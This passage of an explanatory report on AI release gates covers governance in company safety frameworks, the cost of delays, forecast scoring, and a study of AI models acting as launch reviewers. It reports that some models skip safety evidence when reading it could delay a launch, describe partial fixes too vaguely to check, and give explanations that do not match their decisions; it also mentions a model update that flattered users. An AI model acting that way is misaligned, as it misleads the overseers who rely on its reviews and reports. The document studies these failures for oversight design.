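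Some of the rules had changed since the previous index in late 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's executives then had to send their decision to the board and the trust before going ahead. Under the newer policy, they share it after approving the risk report. Meta's older rules referred only to "a leadership team", and the newer version is clearer. Google DeepMind's rules became vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that an earlier version named three councils, which the company later replaced with the "appropriate governance function".

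Meta now names its decision-makers but doesn't clearly separate them from the reviewers. Its director is responsible for the risk assessment and, according to one passage, may also approve the release. Another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Employees' complaints that the company has broken the framework go to the director, the Chief AI Officer and an internal governance team.

Companies generally explain their process for making decisions better than their process for challenging them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies and gave ten of them at least 50% for their go/no-go procedures. Seven companies scored 10% or less for having someone whose role is to challenge management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group earned it 50% on that measure, one of the highest scores. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company that writes little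 down might still have frank arguments in its meetings.

The Future of Life Institute recommends removing OpenAI leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would stop an executive who wants a launch from dismissing a warning, but it would not make the group independent, because the same leadership appoints its members. Reviewers with a veto might also become too cautious if people blamed them for accidents and never for delays. Larch's company lets its chief executive override the risk officer because somebody has to weigh the benefits too. The chief executive must tell the board first, which makes it harder to override the officer just to meet a launch date.

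### The cost of stopping a safe release

Even a well-run gate will delay many releases that would have gone well. Suppose the company faces Larch's decision 100 times and the reviewer's estimates are right. If it always launches immediately, 16 releases end in an emergency restriction, compared with eight if it always waits. The delays cost $1 billion in total and save $1.6 billion.

But in 92 of those 100 cases, the delay prevents nothing. Eighty-four of the models would have been fine anyway, and eight run into trouble despite the extra work. The sales team will remember far more delays that cost $10 million for nothing than delays that prevented trouble, so the company should judge its gate over many releases.

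The gate could also be wrong on average. If the true chance of a restriction were 7.5%, waiting 100 times would save $750 million but leave the company with a net loss of $250 million. The $10 million cost of waiting also covers only the company's own loss. If a million customers would each have gained $7 from getting Larch a month earlier, the full cost would be $17 million, more than the $16 million that waiting saves. The company should count these customers, along with anyone outside the company who might be hurt if Larch went wrong.

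Recording what each delay achieves can help reveal excessive caution. If ten delays in a row turn up no fault worth fixing, the reviewers may be asking for too much, or the extra tests may be too weak to find anything.

### Scoring the forecasts

Larch passes both new tests and launches. Ninety days later, the company scores the sponsor's and the reviewer's forecasts for the version it released. It can't score their forecasts for launching four weeks earlier, because that launch never happened.

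A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Suppose that over 20 releases the sponsors always forecast a 4% chance of a restriction and the reviewers always forecast 16%.

- With one restriction, the sponsors win with an average of 0.048 against 0.060.
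- With two, they tie at 0.094.
- With three, the reviewers win with 0.128 against 0.140.

Twenty releases could take years, and the result would depend on one or two events. The company therefore also asks for forecasts of more common outcomes, such as how many successful safeguard bypasses users will report in the first month. It can then see sooner whose estimates are too optimistic, although someone who predicts small faults well may still be poor at predicting large ones.

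### Reviewing a later update

In the fourth month, Larch's team wants to release an update with three parts. The reviewers, rather than the team, decide how to check each part.

The first part is a new layout for invoices. It doesn't affect the model's answers, so a colleague checks the code and the company runs no safety tests.

The second part, some retraining to shorten Larch's answers, needs automated tests. The company sends the same 1,000 new dangerous requests to the retrained model and to the version that passed the full gate, so that it can catch any gradual decline. The retrained model refuses 96.2% of them and the reviewed version refuses 97%. The company had set a maximum decline of three percentage points and a minimum refusal rate of 95%, so the change goes to a trial with a few users.

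The third part would let Larch make payments of up to $500 without asking. That is a new power, so it has to go through the full gate, even though the code change is small and the model is the same. The team can release the other two parts without waiting for it.

The payment feature could fall into either of two categories under Meta's rules. A significant change, such as adding new tools, requires a new report if it materially increases the model's abilities in a risk area. A "non-material" change keeps the model's existing risk rating. The framework sets no numerical threshold between the two, so a team in a hurry would have a strong incentive to call its change non-material.

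Meta also assesses versions before trying them on a share of users, but only those reasonably likely to be more capable than earlier ones in areas of catastrophic risk. An update like the one that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users would probably not qualify, because the problem was the model's manner, not a new dangerous ability.

### AI models as reviewers

A company that reviews dozens of updates a month will be tempted to give some of the work to an AI model. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether a model would look at the evidence before approving a system.

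The experiment used 900 scenarios in five fields, including healthcare and cybersecurity. In each one, a model had to decide whether to launch a system immediately or inspect safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Inspecting the evidence deducted up to 60 points. In some scenarios, it could trigger a mandatory review instead. When a named report was available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and OpenAI's o3 48%.

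Skipping the report was sometimes the right choice under the game's scoring. If any problem in the report would have caused a failed launch, reading it is worth 150 points multiplied by the chance of a problem, or 15 points at a 10% chance and 105 at a 70% chance. If reading the report deducts 30 points, it is worth reading only at the higher chance. Yet when Tafveez raised the chance from 10% to 70%, inspection rose by only 13 to 21 percentage points in three of the models, while Opus inspected nearly every time anyway.

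The models responded much more strongly to how serious a problem might be. The share of reports that o3 inspected rose from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for the most serious ones. Part of this increase may be due to the type of harm, because only the most serious scenarios involved bias against a protected group.

The result most relevant to a release gate comes from a smaller test with 50 scenarios. All four models always looked at the evidence when doing so had no downside. When looking might lead to a delay or cancellation, o3 looked only 40% of the time and Sonnet 90%, while the other two still always looked. A reviewer that avoids evidence because it might stop the launch is no use as a bias check, even if it responds well to the evidence it does read.

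After bad news, the models halted the launch in 88% to 100% of the cases that called for it. But when they chose to launch with a partial fix, three of the four usually described the fix too vaguely for anyone to check later. Their explanations were also an unreliable guide to their decisions. Tafveez raised the stated chance of a problem in a set of cases where Sonnet had skipped the evidence. Sonnet mentioned the change in more than 90% of its new explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of the cases.

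These were artificial, one-step decisions in which the prompt told the model that evidence might be available. A real reviewer would also have to notice when a test was missing, which may be harder. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so a developer would need to repeat the experiment with the model it planned to use.

Larch's developer could still use an AI reviewer safely if the reviewer did not choose what to read. The developer would give the reviewer every test result and objection, calculate the expected losses separately, and reject any proposed condition that did not name a specific fix and a way to test it. It would also test the reviewer on past releases with known outcomes. These should include sound releases, because a reviewer that always voted to stop would be right about every bad one.

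The chief risk officer would still make the decision. The reviewer should not be Larch or a closely related model, because it might share the faults it is meant to find. Using a rival's hosted model would mean sending unpublished test results to the rival, so the most practical choice may be another developer's open-weight model run on the company's own computers.
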